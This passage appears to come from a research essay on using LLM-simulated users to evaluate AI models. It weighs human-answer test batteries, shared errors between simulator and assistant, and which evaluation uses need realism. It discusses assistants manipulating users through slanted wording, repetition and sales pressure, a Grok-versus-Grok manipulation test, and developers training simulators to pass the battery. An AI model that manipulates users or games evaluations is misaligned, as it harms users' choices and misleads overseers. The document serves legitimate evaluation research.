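The battery is therefore most relevant when an assistant might do harm through wording or defaults, for example by steering people toward an expensive insurance plan. It is much less useful for studying emotional dependence, where it would be better to test how simulated users react when an assistant disappoints them or encourages them to come back.

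### The case for using a battery anyway

Once an evaluator has the human answers, they can repeat the battery in an afternoon for each new model or change to the instructions. Retesting matters because small changes to a simulator can affect the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Collecting human answers to fresh items costs money, which reduces the saving. But the same battery can be used for many evaluations, whereas a direct comparison with real users covers only the assistant and task they tried.

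Known human answers, such as the share of people who keep their current supplier, also give the evaluator a firmer check than an impression of realism, because they don't depend on a judge's preferences. Moore and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge how human their simulated targets seemed, and the one with explicit beliefs scored 81 out of 100, against 80 for real people. But the judge was another language model, which may be biased toward the kind of text the simulator produces.

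The best argument for a battery is that it can expose a bad simulator before anyone relies on it. How much a result should count depends on how often accurate and inaccurate simulators pass. Suppose 30% of the available simulators would be accurate in a particular evaluation, and that 80% of the accurate ones and 40% of the others pass the battery. A simulator that passes then has a 46% chance of being accurate, and one that fails has a 12.5% chance. Passing is helpful evidence, but a simulator that passes is still more likely to be inaccurate than accurate. Failing is a fairly good reason to look for another simulator.

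Nobody has measured how often accurate and inaccurate simulators pass the test. If both passed equally often, the result would not help an evaluator tell them apart, however carefully the evaluator scored it.

### The case against, and how far it goes

The battery has a serious problem because it covers only two or three biases, while an assistant can influence people in many other ways, such as flattery, repetition and false claims. An evaluator can reduce this problem by adding tasks that resemble the suspected harm. Moore and colleagues' repetition test is a good candidate once someone has run it on people. Wang and Hu's comparison of confident and unsure answers is another, and it already has human results.

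There is some support for expecting a simulator that matches human behavior on one task to match it on similar tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes research that treats a match in some scenarios as enough reason to trust the simulator in new ones that differ only in details, such as the number of rounds in a game. Even this inference has no statistical guarantee, and a month of conversations about loneliness differs from a framing task in much more than details.

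Critics can also object that each task asks for one choice, while manipulation may build up over many messages. Placing the choice inside a conversation helps somewhat, because it gives the simulated user some history with the assistant, but it does not show whether the user would give in when the assistant asked a fifth time. To test that, the evaluator needs human answers at several points in a conversation, like those Moore and colleagues collected.

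Hypothetical stakes are a harder problem. A person who imagines changing jobs has nothing at stake, and neither does a simulated user in any task. Many of the human studies that an evaluator would use as the standard, including the medical scenarios and the customer-service tasks, have the same problem. Records of real decisions, such as Chen's sales conversations, avoid it, but they are rare and usually belong to companies.

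Finally, a developer can train a simulator to pass the test. This is harder if the test items are kept private, or if the simulator is tested on a situation it wasn't trained on. Meshi and Goldman's bad assistant is a good model for the second kind of test. An evaluator could adjust a simulator on framing tasks alone and then test it on preselected options or sales pressure. If it improved only on framing, the adjustment would have done little to make it simulate people better in general.

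### When the simulator and the assistant make the same mistakes

A test battery compares the simulator with people, usually using a scripted assistant. It cannot detect an error that appears only when the simulator talks to a particular AI system.

A model might have wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together. If the assistant, the simulated patient and the judge all run on that model, the assistant could repeat the mistake, the patient could accept it, and the judge could mark the advice as correct. The evaluation would then miss the false advice. Even if the judge caught the error, the evaluation would not have tested whether patients question the advice, as some real patients would after remembering a pharmacist's warning or reading the leaflet.

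Habits that a simulated user shares with the assistant can distort an evaluation even when no false belief is involved. The simulated user may find the assistant's explanations unusually clear because both models organize information the same way, or may resist a manipulative message because it would have written something similar. In xAI's manipulation test, for example, both the attacker and the defender were Grok models, so the result may not apply to people or even to other models.

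Results can also look more reliable than they are. When GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer in Seshadri and colleagues' study, the success rate varied by only 1.2 points between runs, the least of any pairing. Each pairing had only three runs, so this could be chance. But if two models do interpret each other's messages unusually well, their results will be steady for a reason unrelated to real users.

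Using a simulator from another company is sensible but only partly solves the problem, because models from different families share many errors. Zerhoudi used people's answers in seven countries to estimate the error common to his six survey simulators, then subtracted it from the simulated answers for five other countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the amount of disagreement among the simulators did not change, so comparing them with one another could not have revealed the error that was removed.

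Disagreement between simulators is still a useful warning of error. Zerhoudi's simulators tended to disagree more where their estimates of differences between countries were wrong, so an evaluator could send the cases with the most disagreement to people first. Setting aside the top 20% lowered the share of wrong estimates among the clear cases from 64% to 55%, so most were still wrong.

### Finding failures, ranking assistants and counting harm

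Some uses of simulated users need much less realism than others, and finding failures needs the least. If an assistant tells a simulated patient to ignore the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, the developer has found a problem, even if the simulated patient would fail every framing task. A person only has to check that a real user could plausibly have sent the same messages.

Simulated users don't need to pass a battery of tests to be useful for finding failures, and too much realism might even be a drawback. An evaluator could deliberately include very gullible, stubborn and confused users to reach more kinds of failure. But if the simulation finds no failures, that doesn't justify confidence in the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and real users brought out different failures, and a simulated patient who always gives a complete history can't reveal how an assistant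 handles an incomplete one.

A biased simulator can still rank assistants correctly if the bias affects every assistant equally, because the error cancels when the evaluator compares them. Zerhoudi found that about two-thirds of the error common to all six simulators canceled this way in comparisons between countries. The average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 points, however, because the remaining error varied by country or by model.

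The simulator's error may also depend on the assistant's tactics. Suppose one assistant uses slanted wording and changes the choices of 20% of real users, while another uses repetition and changes the choices of 5%. A simulator that responds to wording as people do would pass the battery and give the correct 20% for the first assistant. But if repetition sways 40% of its simulated users, it will rank the second assistant as twice as harmful as the first. A pass therefore supports a ranking only among assistants that differ mainly in how they word or arrange the options.

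Zhou and colleagues suggest a practical way to check a ranking of agents. The evaluator compares many agents with simulated users, then has people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each area. If people produce the same ranking, the evaluator has some reason to trust the simulation on the tasks people did not try. If the rankings differ, the evaluator finds out without paying for a full human study.

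Estimating how many people an assistant would harm is the most demanding use of simulated users, because the rates themselves have to be right. The smallest error Wang and Hu found for reliance on AI answers was 22.5 percentage points, or 225 people in every thousand. A simulator could pass a framing battery and still be that far off on a different outcome. *SimAI*, the study of delusion and dependency in simulated patients, says that its safety findings are conditional on the validity of its simulator. Establishing that validity for a count of people harmed requires human data about the same kind of harm.
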